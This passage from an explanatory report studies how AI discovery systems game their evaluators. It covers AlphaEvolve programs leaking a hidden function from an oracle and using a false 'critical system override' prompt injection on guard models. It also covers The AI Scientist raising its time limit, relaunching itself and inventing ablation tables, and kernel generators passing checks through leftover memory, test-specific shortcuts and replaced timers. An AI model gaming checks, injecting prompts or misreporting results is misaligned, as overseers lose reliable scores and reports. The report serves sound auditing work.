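To prevent such exploits, Tao recommends basing the score on the worst case and using either exact arithmetic or interval arithmetic, which keeps a lower and an upper bound for every number. The team did this for the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest flat shape that can get around a corner in a corridor of width 1. AlphaEvolve described the sofa's path as a list of positions. A sofa can fit at every listed position and still cut through a wall while moving from one to the next, so the evaluator counted only the parts of the sofa that provably stayed inside the corridor the whole time.

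With this evaluator, AlphaEvolve came within 0.02% of the best possible sofa. For a three-dimensional version of the problem, it found a sofa with a volume of at least 1.81, compared with estimates of 1.74 and 1.77 for two earlier designs. The search still found good solutions with exploits blocked, but Tao notes that blocking them took non-trivial human effort.

When an evaluator doesn't measure everything the prompt asks for, the result isn't always an exploit. For a tiling problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the prompt asked for a method that works for grids of every size *n*, but the evaluator tested only perfect squares. AlphaEvolve found the best tiling for all perfect squares, but its results for other sizes were inconsistent. The tilings were genuine, but the search had optimised what the evaluator measured, and the instruction in the prompt didn't make up for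 the missing tests.

### The function-guessing game

Georgiev and colleagues also let AlphaEvolve write programs that could call language models. In one experiment, the program had to identify hidden mathematical functions. It earned 1,000 units of play money for each correct guess and paid 1 unit to learn a function's value at a point. For 10 units, it could send a simple question to an "oracle", a language model that had access to the function, or consult another model that didn't. The functions became harder as the game went on, and the game ended after five wrong guesses.

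At first the programs sent sensible queries, such as whether the function was periodic. They then passed the answers to the second model and prompted it to write code that would find the exact function.

Each program had to play with about a hundred hidden functions, which required hundreds of calls to the oracle, so the team could afford only a very cheap model for that role. The team had instructed the model never to reveal the whole function, but some phrasings of a question led it to begin its answer by repeating the function, for example by stating that it was easy to decide whether 1/(*x* + 6) was periodic. The best programs then specialised in getting the oracle to repeat the function as quickly as possible. A program lost 10 units for each question and gained 1,000 for a correct guess, so one leak could bring a net gain of 990.

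The programs exploited a loophole, since they sent their queries through the permitted channel. Their final answers were correct. But their score overstated how well they could work out an unknown function, because they would have failed with an oracle that followed its instructions.

To fix this, the team allowed the oracle to answer only "yes" or "no" and counted any other reply as "yes". That stopped the leak, but the cheap model still often gave wrong answers about complicated functions. The resulting programs did better than programs without access to language models, though they were less reliable than the team had hoped.

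### The three-guards puzzle

The second experiment used a logic puzzle in the style of Raymond Smullyan's puzzle books. Gemini, Google's language model, seemed to have learned the solutions to several published puzzles, so the team invented a new one.

Three guards stand in front of three doors. One is an angel who always tells the truth, and one is a devil who always lies. The third is a gatekeeper who tells the truth if the question is about the prize behind Door A and lies otherwise. The player doesn't know which guard is which. The doors hide prizes of $0, $100 and $110, in an unknown order. The player may ask two yes-or-no questions and then opens a door.

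You can win the $110 every time by asking questions of the form "If I asked you whether the $110 is behind Door A, would you say yes?" The angel answers truthfully. The devil would lie about the prize, but he also lies about what he would say, so the two lies cancel out. The gatekeeper tells the truth twice if the question concerns Door A and lies twice if it doesn't, so his answer is also right. You can find out whether the prize is behind Door A with one question. If it isn't, you can find out where it is by asking about Door B.

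AlphaEvolve had to write a program that chose what to ask, which guard to ask and which door to open. The guards can be arranged in six orders and so can the prizes, which makes 36 possible games. The evaluator ran all 36, with cheap language models playing the guards, and scored the program by its average winnings. Opening a door at random earns $70 on average.

The search started from a strategy worse than random and found the perfect one within minutes. But the perfect strategy earned only $83 on average, because the cheap models couldn't reliably answer its convoluted questions. If a wrong door is worth $50 on average, the program must have opened one in about 16 of the 36 games.

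AlphaEvolve's written reasoning identified the guards' handling of the logic as the bottleneck, and the next programs tried other wordings. Georgiev and colleagues list some of the first questions and what they earned:

| What the program asked | Average winnings |
|---|---|
| The truth-forcing question in plain form | $83 |
| The same question, reworded | $93 |
| A longer version that told the guard to listen carefully | $94 |
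| A direct question, presented as an "objective fact-check" | $96 |
| A direct question, with a request to answer as the angel would | $98 |
| A direct question, after a false report of a system error | $103 |
| A direct question, after a false "critical system override" | $110 |

After $94, AlphaEvolve proposed in its written reasoning to replace the logical question with a prompt injection, which is text designed to override a language model's instructions. It wrote, "we attack the framework of the simulation itself". The last question in the table told the guard that its personality was suspended and that it must now answer truthfully as an angel.

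Some of the steps in the table are too small to mean much. One game that wins $0 instead of $110 lowers the average by about $3, so the difference between $93 and $94 could easily be chance. The rise from $94 to $110 corresponds to roughly ten more games with the right door.

There is a reasonable case that this wasn't gaming. The program's logic was already right and should have earned $110, but the evaluator had scored it too low. On this view, the program only gained the score it should already have had. The player's goal was also to maximise winnings, and the puzzle set no limits on the wording of the questions.

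This defence works for the first three questions in the table. The rewording made the questions easier for a weak model to understand, and guards who followed the rules perfectly would still have given the right answers.

It doesn't work for the override, which abandons the solution. That program asks a guard directly whether the $110 is behind Door B and opens Door B if the answer is yes. If the guards follow the rules, an angel tells the truth, so the program can win up to $110. A devil lies, and so does the gatekeeper, because the question isn't about Door A. With either of them, the program always opens a wrong door, which is worth $50 on average. The program is equally likely to ask each guard, so it wins at most (110 + 50 + 50)/3 = $70 on average, no better than opening a door at random.

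The evaluator therefore ranked the two programs in the wrong order. With proper guards, the logical program would win $110 and the override program at most $70, but the evaluator scored them at $83 and $110. This meets Skalse and colleagues' definition of a hackable score, where the true goal is winnings with proper guards and the proxy is winnings with the cheap models.

The override used a loophole, because the text reached the guard as an ordinary question. It was close to tampering because it switched off rules the evaluator had given the guard, but it did not change any code or stored data.

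An evaluator can also encourage gaming by scoring good work too low. In this case, once the logic was perfect, a program could earn more only by changing how the guards responded. A more capable guard model would probably have given the logical program its full $110, leaving no way to earn more through manipulation.

This case also gives better evidence about the language model's role than Novikov's account does. The model's output included a description of the weakness and a proposed attack, so the exploit was not just an accident that selection had preserved.

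### Language models as judges

Dharna and colleagues describe two further systems in which a search exploited a model that judged its results. Pourcel and colleagues built ACES to generate varied programming puzzles. One language model wrote a puzzle and its solution. After a check that the code was correct, a second model labelled the programming skills the puzzle required, such as recursion. The system sorted the puzzles by these labels and tried to fill an archive with puzzles for every combination of skills.

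In an experiment that started with only three puzzles in the archive, the first model began adding comments that listed complex skills to simple code that had nothing to do with them. The second model copied the skills from the comments instead of analysing the code. Most of the archive filled up, and the system appeared to have produced a wide range of sophisticated puzzles. The researchers fixed this by showing the second model only the solution's code, without the comments.

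Samvelyan and colleagues built Rainbow Teaming to find prompts that make a language model give unsafe answers, so that developers can test its safeguards. A second model estimated the probability that each answer was unsafe, and the search kept the prompts with the highest estimates. Some of these prompts did get unsafe answers, but others led the evaluator to classify safe answers as unsafe, and these ineffective prompts filled the archive. Samvelyan explains that the prompts were very different from anything the target model or the evaluator had been trained on. This is an example of extremal Goodhart. The researchers switched to a judge that compares answers with each other, which proved harder to fool.

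Both cases were loophole use, because the judges received their input in the normal way. The remedies also differ in how much they rule out. A labeller that never receives the comments can't copy from them, though variable names could still lead to wrong labels. A judge that compares answers may be harder to exploit, but it is still a language model reading text that the search produced.

### Missing counts and selected stories

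These reports show that evaluator gaming happens in discovery systems and explain in some detail how, but they don't show how often. Georgiev and colleagues set out to report every problem they tried, including the failures, so Quanta Magazine could count the improvements and matches. There is no similar count for cheating. The closest thing to a rate is the phrase "always eventually", but it applies to only one problem, and the number of runs isn't given.

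Novikov's account doesn't include a count, so it is compatible with very different rates. If one candidate in ten million altered the stored answer in memory, a FunSearch run with a million samples would have about a 10% chance of producing such a candidate. If the rate were one in ten thousand, the run would produce about a hundred. The account also can't show whether newer models game their evaluators more often than older ones.

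The way researchers collected the stories makes them even less suitable for estimating rates. Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on mailing lists and chose 32 of the 90 submissions for a "greatest hits" collection. Dharna and colleagues looked for surprising behaviour, and 16 of their 26 anecdotes are new accounts by the scientists involved. Few people would submit a story about an evaluator that worked. Novikov's account appeared more than two years after the FunSearch paper and includes no code for the exploits, so outsiders can't check the details. The puzzle report is stronger evidence because it gives the questions and their scores.

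Developers' reports also cover only the gaming they noticed. A ratio far above a proven limit of 0.411 is obviously wrong, and so is a polygon whose corners coincide. An exploit that raised the best known ratio from 0.37 to 0.38 would have looked like a modest discovery until someone recalculated the ratio with a different method.

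## The AI Scientist's time limit, checked against its released code

The best-known story of a discovery system trying to escape a limit is about The AI Scientist. In August 2024, its developers reported that it had edited code to give its experiments more time, and early press coverage described an AI modifying its own code. The prompts and code the developers released suggest that, after receiving a time-out error, a language model only changed a number in the file it was supposed to edit.

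### What the developers reported

Lu and colleagues describe the incidents in one paragraph near the end of their paper. In one run, the model edited the experiment script to launch itself again, and the number of Python processes kept growing until someone intervened. In another, the model changed the script to save a checkpoint, a copy of the network in training, after every update step, which took up nearly a terabyte of storage. The model also occasionally imported unfamiliar Python libraries.

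When an experiment ran for too long, the model "in some cases" tried to raise the time limit instead of making the experiment faster. A published screenshot shows one such edit, from two hours to four. Lu and colleagues don't say how many cases there were, although the system could produce hundreds of papers in a week. They also don't say whether any experiment ran past two hours as a result.

The AI Scientist paper attributes these outcomes to "minimal direct sandboxing". It recommends running the system in a sandbox, a closed environment that restricts what a program can reach, with a cap on storage and no internet access except to the literature database Semantic Scholar.

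The lack of restrictions sometimes helped. The team had forgotten to create the results folder in one template, and every run that produced a paper had found and fixed the error. Creating a missing folder and raising a time limit both remove the cause of an error. The developers wanted only the first edit, but an error message alone doesn't show which edits are wanted.

### From the experiment script to "its own code"

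According to the paper, the relaunch command was in "the experiment file". But Lu and colleagues wrote under the heading "The AI Scientist Bloopers" in the announcement on Sakana AI's website that the system had modified and launched "its own execution script". A reader could easily take that to mean the software that runs The AI Scientist, which is a separate program from the experiment.

The technology site Ars Technica reported that the system "began unexpectedly modifying its own code", according to an early version of its article quoted by Slashdot. A later version, *Research AI model unexpectedly modified its own code to extend runtime* (2024), instead describes the system "attempting to modify its own experiment code". Both changes matter, because an attempt can fail and editing the experiment code was the model's job.

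Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) saw a warning in the story. In *Danger, AI Scientist, Danger*, he described the model as "deliberately editing the code" to remove its restrictions. He classed the extra time, storage and processes as instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will all tend to acquire resources because resources help with almost any goal. He also called the case a harmless toy example and quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg, who thought that much depended on how well the system understood what it was trying to do.

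### The objection from a reader of the code

In the comments under Mowshowitz's post on the forum LessWrong, the user nostalgebraist compared the screenshots with the released code. The release contains two programs that the public accounts had conflated. The experiment script, experiment.py, trains a small network, and the model edits it. The harness, perform_experiments.py, prompts the model for edits, runs the edited script and returns the results or errors to the model. According to nostalgebraist, the model can't modify the harness.

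The screenshot shows an edit to the experiment script. The edited code compares the current time with a start time stored in a variable called "og_t0". The released templates have timing code with the same variable name, but the harness enforces the limit, not the templates. Nostalgebraist therefore suspected that the screenshot came from an earlier version whose experiment script contained the limit.

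Doubling the time limit in the script would have doubled the available time only if no other limit applied. If the harness stops every script after 7,200 seconds (two hours), a four-hour limit inside the script has no effect.

Nostalgebraist also found nothing in the released prompts or code comments that told the model to leave the limit alone. The model's notes fit this reading. After a message reported that run 2 had timed out after 7,200 seconds, the model proposed editing the experiment script to "increase the timeout limit or add a mechanism to handle timeouts". The system was built to respond this way, since the harness sends both crashes and time-outs to the coding assistant to fix, and a longer limit is one way to fix a time-out.

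The relaunch has a similar explanation. The prompt states that after each change "we will run the command" that starts the experiment script, and adds in capitals that the proposed change "must use this command format". The developers meant that the edited script had to work when the harness ran that command. Nostalgebraist thinks the model took this as an instruction to put the command in the script. The model's note described the edit as starting the next experiment automatically once the current one had finished, but a script that launches itself at the end of every run will do so forever.

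Nostalgebraist dismissed the checkpoints as a waste of time and storage rather than an attempt to gain resources. A terabyte of old copies doesn't help an experiment succeed, so instrumental convergence is a poor explanation for saving them.

Another commenter compared the model to a junior engineer who misunderstands what a failing test is for and raises its time-out to make it pass. The commenter still found the behaviour concerning, because a limit fails in the same way whether the model misunderstands it or disregards it. The difference matters for the remedy, since a sentence in the prompt could correct a misunderstanding but might have no effect on a model that disregards limits.

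### What public copies of the code confirm

Outsiders can check much of this. The prompt has the same wording in the paper's appendix and in *perform_experiments.py*, a reader's notes on the released harness. It gives the idea to test, the maximum number of runs, the baseline results and the command, but doesn't mention a time limit.

The harness and the experiment script are also separate files. In a copy of the release that the user pradachan uploaded to the code-sharing site Hugging Face, the harness is in the same folder as the code for generating ideas and reviewing papers. The experiment script for one research area is in a different folder, with that area's plotting code and seed ideas.

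The evidence that the released harness contains the timer is mainly nostalgebraist's reading of the code, but the paper is consistent with it. Lu and colleagues list a 7,200-second experiment time-out among the system's general settings, next to the caps on experiments and attempts. They don't present it as part of any template.

The release doesn't show what the experiment script looked like when the model edited it. The screenshots match none of the released experiment logs, and nostalgebraist asked the developers on GitHub to clarify. Nostalgebraist acknowledged that the earlier script might have had a comment next to the limit with an instruction not to change it. Such a comment would weaken the objection considerably, but the edit would still have been to the experiment script, not to the program that runs The AI Scientist.

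### The developers' later account

Two years later, the developers retold the story in the collection by Dharna and colleagues. Cong Lu and Jeff Clune co-wrote both papers, so the second account is not independent confirmation. The developers write that they gave the system a two-hour budget and that it "occasionally tried sneaky ways to run code for longer". The accompanying figure shows the change from two hours to four and shows the relaunch command inside the experiment script.

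That supports part of nostalgebraist's account of the relaunch, although the developers again refer to the system's "own execution script". They don't say which program enforced the time limit, whether the prompt or a comment marked it as fixed, or whether the edit gave the system any extra time. Dharna and colleagues describe the limits as "hardcoded", which could apply to a number in either file.

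The developers now describe a "controlled sandbox", but the 2024 paper reports minimal sandboxing, and nostalgebraist concluded that there was none. The team may have run the system on a separate machine without adding restrictions to the code. Any sandbox they used must have been loose, because one run filled nearly a terabyte of storage, and processes multiplied until someone stepped in.

### Limit-breaking at most

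None of the three incidents involved a false score. The time-limit edit didn't change how the script measured its results, so it was neither tampering nor loophole use. It was limit-breaking if the number in the script was the real limit and the developers meant it to be fixed. If the harness stopped the script anyway, the edit was a failed attempt to break the limit.

Extra time could still have affected the results indirectly. If a new method trains for four hours and the baseline for two, the new method may do better only because it trained longer. Lu and colleagues note that the system already struggled to control for running time in its comparisons.

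| Incident | Did it falsify a score? | Did it exceed a limit? | Type of gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time limit raised from two hours to four | No | Unknown | Limit-breaking at most |
| Script relaunched itself | No | Probably, since the prompt set a maximum number of runs | Limit-breaking, apparently by accident |
| Checkpoint saved after every step | No | No storage limit reported | None |

The relaunch probably did exceed the prompt's maximum number of runs, which the paper's settings put at five, because a script that launches itself endlessly soon passes that number. But the extra runs brought no known benefit, and someone eventually had to stop them by hand, so a mistake is the more likely explanation.

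Calling the time-limit edit deliberate evasion would require evidence that the model had information that the limit was fixed and went around it anyway. An explicit instruction in the original prompt or script would be some evidence. Concealment would be stronger evidence, for example if the model had raised the limit and then described the experiment in its notes as a two-hour run. In the screenshot, it proposed the change openly. Misunderstanding would also be a much less plausible explanation if the harness had stopped the script at two hours and the model had then started a background process to continue training.

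A simple experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers could restore a time limit to the experiment script, choose experiments that exceed it, and run the system 100 times with the released prompt and 100 times with a sentence added to explain that the limit is fixed. If the model raised the limit in 20 runs with the released prompt and in none with the added sentence, misunderstanding would explain the edits well. If it raised the limit about as often with the added sentence, it would be disregarding an instruction.

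### Misleading results in the papers

The same paper contains a clearer case of evaluator gaming, unrelated to time limits. One template trains a small language model to predict the next character in a text, such as the works of Shakespeare. Lu and colleagues report that a few of the system's ideas "effectively cheat" by leaking information about later characters to the model.

The usual score is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options the network is choosing between. A network that guesses evenly among 50 characters has a perplexity of 50, and one that always gives the right character full probability has a perplexity of 1. If the network's input includes the character it has to predict, it can copy that character and get a nearly perfect score without learning to predict anything. This is loophole use, because the script calculates the score in the normal way but the result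 overstates how good the predictions are. Lu and colleagues don't say whether the model wrote the leak on purpose, and a programming mistake would have the same effect.

The system also made errors when it compared or reported results. It sometimes changed a metric and then compared the new number with the old baseline. For example, suppose the baseline's average squared error is 0.40, and a new version of the script divides the squared error by two. The same predictions would now score 0.20, and a paper could present this as a 50% improvement. The system also had trouble telling which of two numbers was larger.

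In rare cases, The AI Scientist invented results. An early writing prompt always required ablation studies, which remove one part of a method at a time to measure what each contributes. When the system hadn't run any, the model sometimes made up a whole table of ablation results. The developers fixed this by telling the model to report only results it had directly observed. But it still frequently invented details such as the hardware used, and one of the papers the team highlighted contained an invented plot. Lu and colleagues advise readers not to take the papers' scientific content at face value.

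According to the developers' figures for GPT-4o, 14 of the 44 language-modelling ideas that passed the novelty check failed at the experiment stage, before there was anything to report. So did 29 of 51 in another research area.

*AI Scientist in Practice* (2025), an outside replication from the University of Siegen, repeated and extended The AI Scientist's experiments with GPT-4o and compared the system's output with the original paper's claims. The team kept to the original settings where it could and documented every deviation. It also published its logs, prompts, modified code and the generated papers, so others can check a paper's results against the run that produced them.

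*The AI Scientist: How done it* (2025), a walk-through on the website of the software company Weights & Biases, describes a run on a model of how infectious diseases spread. The system completed a simulation and wrote a paper, but its own reviewer rejected the paper for lack of real-world applicability. On a second topic, the system didn't complete all the steps. More detailed templates helped it get further, so some of its apparent research ability depends on code that a person writes beforehand.

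### Version 2 and peer review

Lu and colleagues designed the second version of The AI Scientist to work without a human-written template. It wrote three papers, which the team submitted to a workshop at a machine-learning conference. One passed peer review, and the team withdrew it as planned. The team judged that none of the three met its own standard for the main conference track.

Lu and colleagues report that the workshop accepted 70% of submissions. If each of the three papers independently had a 70% chance of acceptance, the probability that at least one would be accepted was 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%. The expected number of acceptances was 2.1, and the chance of one or none was about 22%. The result is therefore compatible with papers of ordinary workshop quality or somewhat worse. Acceptance is weak evidence that the reported results were correct, because peer reviewers usually judge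 the written paper and don't rerun the code.

Version 2 has some protection against invented results. *Inside the Autonomous AI Scientist Featured in Nature*, by the newsletter writer codepointer, explains that the experiment scripts save their measurements to data files, and that the system restricts what the language model can see at each stage and checks its output. This makes it harder for the model to invent a number while writing a paper, but it doesn't guarantee that the number means what the paper claims. For example, a network that copies the next character still produces a real measurement, and the system would save it like any other.

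Sakana AI announced in March 2026 that its AI Scientist work had been published in Nature, and it has released the code for both versions. The main risks named in the abstract are an extra burden on peer reviewers and noise in the scientific literature, not runaway code. The published system still has time limits. Containers and storage caps, which the team recommended in 2024, would limit the damage from endless relaunches and unnecessary checkpoints. They wouldn't protect a time limit written into the experiment script, because the model needs to edit that script to do its work. The timer has to run outside the script, and nostalgebraist found that it already did in the 2024 release.

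## Outside audits: the AI CUDA Engineer and later GPU code generators

In February 2025, six months after The AI Scientist, Sakana AI announced a second discovery system, the AI CUDA Engineer, which writes fast programs for graphics processors (GPUs). The company released tens of thousands of these programs with its report, so outsiders could run them. Within four days, outsiders had found some that scored well without performing the required computation.

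### How evaluators score GPU kernels

A kernel is a small program that carries out one calculation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a GPU. Thousands of threads run its code in parallel, each on a different part of the data. Kernels take up most of the computing time of large AI models, so faster kernels save money. *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), a study by METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, gives a rough estimate of at least hundreds of millions of dollars a year worldwide.

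Most researchers use PyTorch, a Python library that calls ready-made kernels, instead of writing their own. KernelBench, a benchmark from Stanford University, tests whether language models can write faster kernels, usually in NVIDIA's language CUDA. Its three main levels contain 100 single operations, 100 short chains of operations and 50 whole neural networks. In each task, the model gets a reference program in PyTorch and must write code that produces the same output in less time.

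The evaluator compiles the candidate, runs it and the reference on the same random inputs, and compares the outputs. If they agree within a small tolerance, it times the candidate and calculates

speed-up = reference's running time / candidate's running time.

A candidate that takes half as long as the reference scores 2. Leaving out part of the calculation also saves time, and the comparison of outputs is the only check against this.

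### The announcement and the recheck

*The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes a system much like the evolutionary ones above. A language model first translates a PyTorch program into a working kernel. The search then produces 40 more kernels in ten batches of four, and each prompt includes up to five earlier correct kernels, ordered from slowest to fastest.

Sakana AI claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times on common operations, but the median over all 250 tasks was 1.34 times. The project page for *The AI CUDA Engineer* lists the most extreme results, including 381 times for instance normalisation, which rescales data to a standard mean and spread, and 147 times for multiplying two lower triangular matrices, which have only zeros above the diagonal.

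A rough calculation casts doubt on the 147-fold speedup. Multiplying two full *n* × *n* matrices takes *n*³ multiplications. If both matrices are lower triangular, all but about *n*³/6 of these involve a known zero, and skipping them reduces the work by a factor of about six. Special matrix hardware on recent GPUs, which the reference didn't use, can add a factor of up to eight. Together these give a speedup of up to about 48, assuming that PyTorch's own multiplication is otherwise efficient.

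Readers on Twitter rechecked a kernel that Sakana AI had reported as about 150 times faster than PyTorch, probably this one. With the test corrected, it was about three times slower. It had passed by returning memory that still held the reference's result. A toy version of the exploit looks like this:

```
def check(reference, candidate, inputs):
    result = reference(inputs)       # result is in GPU memory block M
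    expected = copy_to_cpu(result)
    free(result)                     # M is available, but not erased
    output = candidate(inputs)
    return copy_to_cpu(output) == expected

def candidate(inputs):
    output = new_block()             # receives M with its old contents
    return output                    # calculates nothing
```

Suppose one matrix has the rows (1, 0) and (2, 3), and the other has the rows (4, 0) and (5, 6). Their product has the rows (4, 0) and (23, 18), so block M contains 4, 0, 23 and 18 after the reference runs. The evaluator keeps a copy and frees the block, which marks the memory as available but doesn't erase it, because erasing would take time. The candidate then requests a block of the same size, receives M and returns it without writing to it. The outputs match, and the candidate has taken almost no time.

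If the evaluator runs the candidate first, the product doesn't exist yet, so M holds whatever an earlier program left there and the check fails. A kernel that really multiplies the matrices passes in either order, so swapping the order exposes the exploit even if nobody reads the kernel's code.

This was loophole use because the candidate returned its output in the normal way and changed nothing in the evaluator, unlike the FunSearch candidate that overwrote a stored answer. A candidate could also use this loophole by accident. *Kevin* (2025), a paper on training a model to write kernels, describes the same flaw in KernelBench's own evaluator, where a kernel that computed only part of the output could pass because the rest of the block already held the correct values. An unfinished kernel also runs faster, so a search would tend to keep it.

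Similar problems had appeared before Sakana AI's report. Six days earlier, METR wrote that it had removed one result that was "way too fast", probably because it had reused the reference's memory. According to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Halfacree, 2025), Sakana AI had also caught its system reusing results from an earlier PyTorch run and discarded them before the launch. Lange and colleagues write that they checked their top kernels on a range of inputs, but more inputs don't help against this exploit if the reference always runs first, because it leaves a fresh correct answer in memory every time.

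Import AI (2025), a newsletter, covered the claim and the exploit together on 24 February. By then Sakana AI had apologised. In a statement that Halfacree quotes, the company admitted that the system avoided the correctness check "in a number of cases" and could find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. In an amended version of its report, the company credits the Twitter user @main_horse and says the system avoided the check in "a small percentage of cases". Neither document gives an exact figure. In the amended report's charts, the best speed-ups are about 4.1 for instance normalisation and 4.4 for the triangular matrices.

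### The revised paper and its stricter benchmark

In September 2025, Lange, Sun and colleagues published the full revision, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. They ran a newer version of the system on the 200 KernelBench tasks that consist of single operations or short chains of operations. The average speed-up was 3.13, but it fell to 1.49 when they left out the tasks they considered flawed. Their tables list 88 flawed tasks, whose average speed-up must have been about 5.2 if both figures are ordinary averages over tasks.

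The paper prints two quite different kernels that it calls cheating. One multiplies a diagonal matrix by a full matrix 51 times faster than PyTorch. The PyTorch reference fills in all the zeros around the diagonal and performs a full multiplication. The kernel instead multiplies each row of the full matrix by the matching diagonal entry, which gives the right answer for every input. It's hard to call this gaming, because the kernel does the intended work and its score is high because the reference was wasteful.

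The other kernel, with a speed-up of 124, handles a chain that starts with a convolution (a sliding weighted sum) and later applies softmax. Softmax turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1:

share of *x*ᵢ = exp(*x*ᵢ) / (exp(*x*₁) + … + exp(*x*ₖ)).

In this task the list has only one number, so its share is always 1, whatever the convolution produced. The kernel writes the resulting constant. Its code still contains the convolution loops but never uses their result. The output is correct, but a user who wanted a fast convolution doesn't get one. This is closer to loophole use, though the task's designer is partly to blame.

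Sakana AI's original report had highlighted this same task, with a speed-up of 84. It had also highlighted another task, with a speed-up of 112. The reference for that task always returns zero, as *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) later pointed out, so a kernel that wrote only zeros would have passed.

Auditors disagree about how many tasks are flawed. METR's filters removed 45 of 250, mostly because the output hardly depended on the input. Zhang and colleagues dropped three. Sakana AI excluded the most, 88, because it also asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, which references were inefficient. About 60 of those exclusions were based only on the model's judgement. The fall from 3.13 to 1.49 therefore reflects the removal of both gamed tasks and tasks whose reference was easy to beat.

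Sakana AI's replacement benchmark, robust-kbench, tests each kernel with several starting states and input sizes. It also includes the backward pass, which networks need for training. The best speed-up was about 2.5 times in the forward pass and smaller in the backward pass. The kernels for two simple operations lost some of their speed advantage on input sizes that the search hadn't used, while one for a block of an image-recognition network kept its advantage. Sakana AI has since replaced the text of its original announcement with the revised paper's abstract.

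### Newer models on KernelBench

Zhang and colleagues tested seven models in May 2026. Each model wrote five kernels per task from a single prompt, and only the fastest correct kernel counted. Under the standard procedure, the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had an average speed-up of 1.43 over PyTorch. Under a stricter procedure, its speed-up fell to 0.88, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average.

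Most of that drop came from Zhang and colleagues switching on the GPU's special matrix hardware for the reference, and had nothing to do with gaming. The standard reference leaves this hardware off, although a user can turn it on with one line of code. A kernel that used the hardware looked fast only because the reference did not use it.

They also added hidden correctness tests, which multiply the usual inputs by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. KernelBench draws its inputs from between 0 and 1, so ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, leaves them unchanged. GPT-5.5 wrote a ReLU kernel that returned the input unchanged if it had the exact dimensions used in the test, and otherwise ran a correct kernel. This scored a speed-up of 374. Tests with other dimensions would have missed the shortcut because they trigger the correct code, but the test with negative inputs catches it.

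The hidden tests alone changed the result for 11.6% of problems, but this figure isn't a rate of gaming because the tests also catch unintentional numerical errors. Zhang and colleagues then had two language models read the code of the 453 kernels that still beat PyTorch. Both models flagged the same six, and a manual review confirmed four as exploits, or about 0.9% of the 453. The true share could be higher, because the review covered only kernels that both models had flagged, and one of them, GPT-5.5, had written some of the kernels.

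An earlier audit by Zhu and colleagues, which Zhang and colleagues cite, used test cases written by a language model and found that KernelBench overestimated correctness by 31% on single operations. This figure, too, includes ordinary mistakes.

### Exploits that recur

In *SOL-ExecBench*, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA ran a kernel-writing agent on 235 problems taken from real AI models and flagged 14.5% of its submissions as reward hacking. They had already removed problems with loopholes that the agent exploited, so the rate on an unscreened set would probably have been higher. This is a share of submissions, and one problem can have many, so it can't be compared directly with the shares of problems or surviving kernels above.

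Several of the same tricks appear in studies with different models and evaluators:

| Exploit | Why it scores well | Type | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return leftover memory | The reference's answer is still there | Loophole use | METR; *Kevin*; Lange and colleagues |
| Return a stored output | The kernel skips the calculation on later runs | Loophole use | Lin and colleagues |
| Use a shortcut that fits the test inputs | The test never tries other values | Loophole use | Zhang and colleagues |
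| Use less precise numbers than the task requires | The error stays within the tolerance | Loophole use | Lin and colleagues |
| Move work to a second GPU queue | The timer may stop before the work is done | Loophole use | Lin and colleagues |
| Replace the timing function | The evaluator records a false time | Tampering | Lin and colleagues |

METR also removed 17 solutions that used extra GPU queues, but only because it couldn't time them reliably. Programmers have legitimate reasons to use several queues, so these 17 removals shouldn't be counted as cases of cheating.

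Some exploits don't use a custom kernel for the real calculation. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists six types that appeared during reinforcement learning. In one, the program calls PyTorch's own operation. In another, it does the same and then copies the result with a custom kernel, so the code appears to contain new work. In a third, it adds zeros and multiplies by ones. The outputs are all correct, so a correctness check can't show whether PyTorch or a custom kernel did the calculation.

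Lin and colleagues compare each kernel's time with a "speed-of-light" bound, the shortest time in which the hardware could run it. If a kernel has to move 2 gigabytes and the GPU's memory can move 4,000 gigabytes per second, it needs at least half a millisecond. A measured time below a correct bound means that the kernel skipped work or the timing was wrong. An exploit that only makes a slow kernel look decent would stay above the bound, so catching it would require another check.

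Averages can hide a few absurd results. *CUDA-L1* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports an average speed-up of 3.12 on KernelBench, with a median of 1.42 and a peak of 120. The peak is as high as the fake speed-ups that Sakana AI found, though these numbers don't prove gaming. If one of 250 tasks scores 120 instead of 1, the ordinary average rises by almost 0.5. The geometric mean, which METR and Zhang and colleagues use, rises by about 2%, and the median barely changes.

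### Public kernels, missing search histories

Outsiders can recheck Sakana AI's results, unlike developers' anecdotes about FunSearch, because its archive contains 30,615 kernels along with the reference programs, speed measurements and error messages. Sakana AI's evaluator marked 17,481 of the kernels as correct. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) re-screened part of the archive for a comparison on 59 tasks. For each task, the reviewers examined the fastest kernel marked correct. If it gamed the test or only called PyTorch, they rejected it and examined the next fastest. They relied on Sakana AI's reported speed-ups and didn't run the kernels, so they would have missed a timing error in a kernel that looked legitimate.

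The report's description of the archive doesn't mention the prompts or the models' reasoning. An outsider can tell that a kernel returned leftover memory, but not whether a model planned this or wrote an unfinished kernel that the search kept. The share of gamed kernels in an archive also doesn't show how likely a model is to write an exploit on a fresh attempt, because later kernels may have inherited the trick from earlier ones.

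GPT-5.5 wrote the ReLU shortcut in response to a single prompt, without earlier kernels or scores to build on, so evolutionary search can't have produced it. The prompt did include the test's inputs and dimensions. When Zhang and colleagues removed this information and had the models rewrite the four exploits that had survived the hidden tests, none of the exploits reappeared. Four cases are few, but they suggest that the models had used the test details in the prompt.

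## Observation in use: mathematicians' experiments and logged runs

Evidence of how users responded to exploits, and when in a run the exploits appeared, comes from a study of mathematicians who worked with AlphaEvolve and from several projects whose developers traced exploits to particular edits. An archive of finished programs, such as the AI CUDA Engineer's, doesn't record this information.

### Eleven mathematicians and 2,300 experiments

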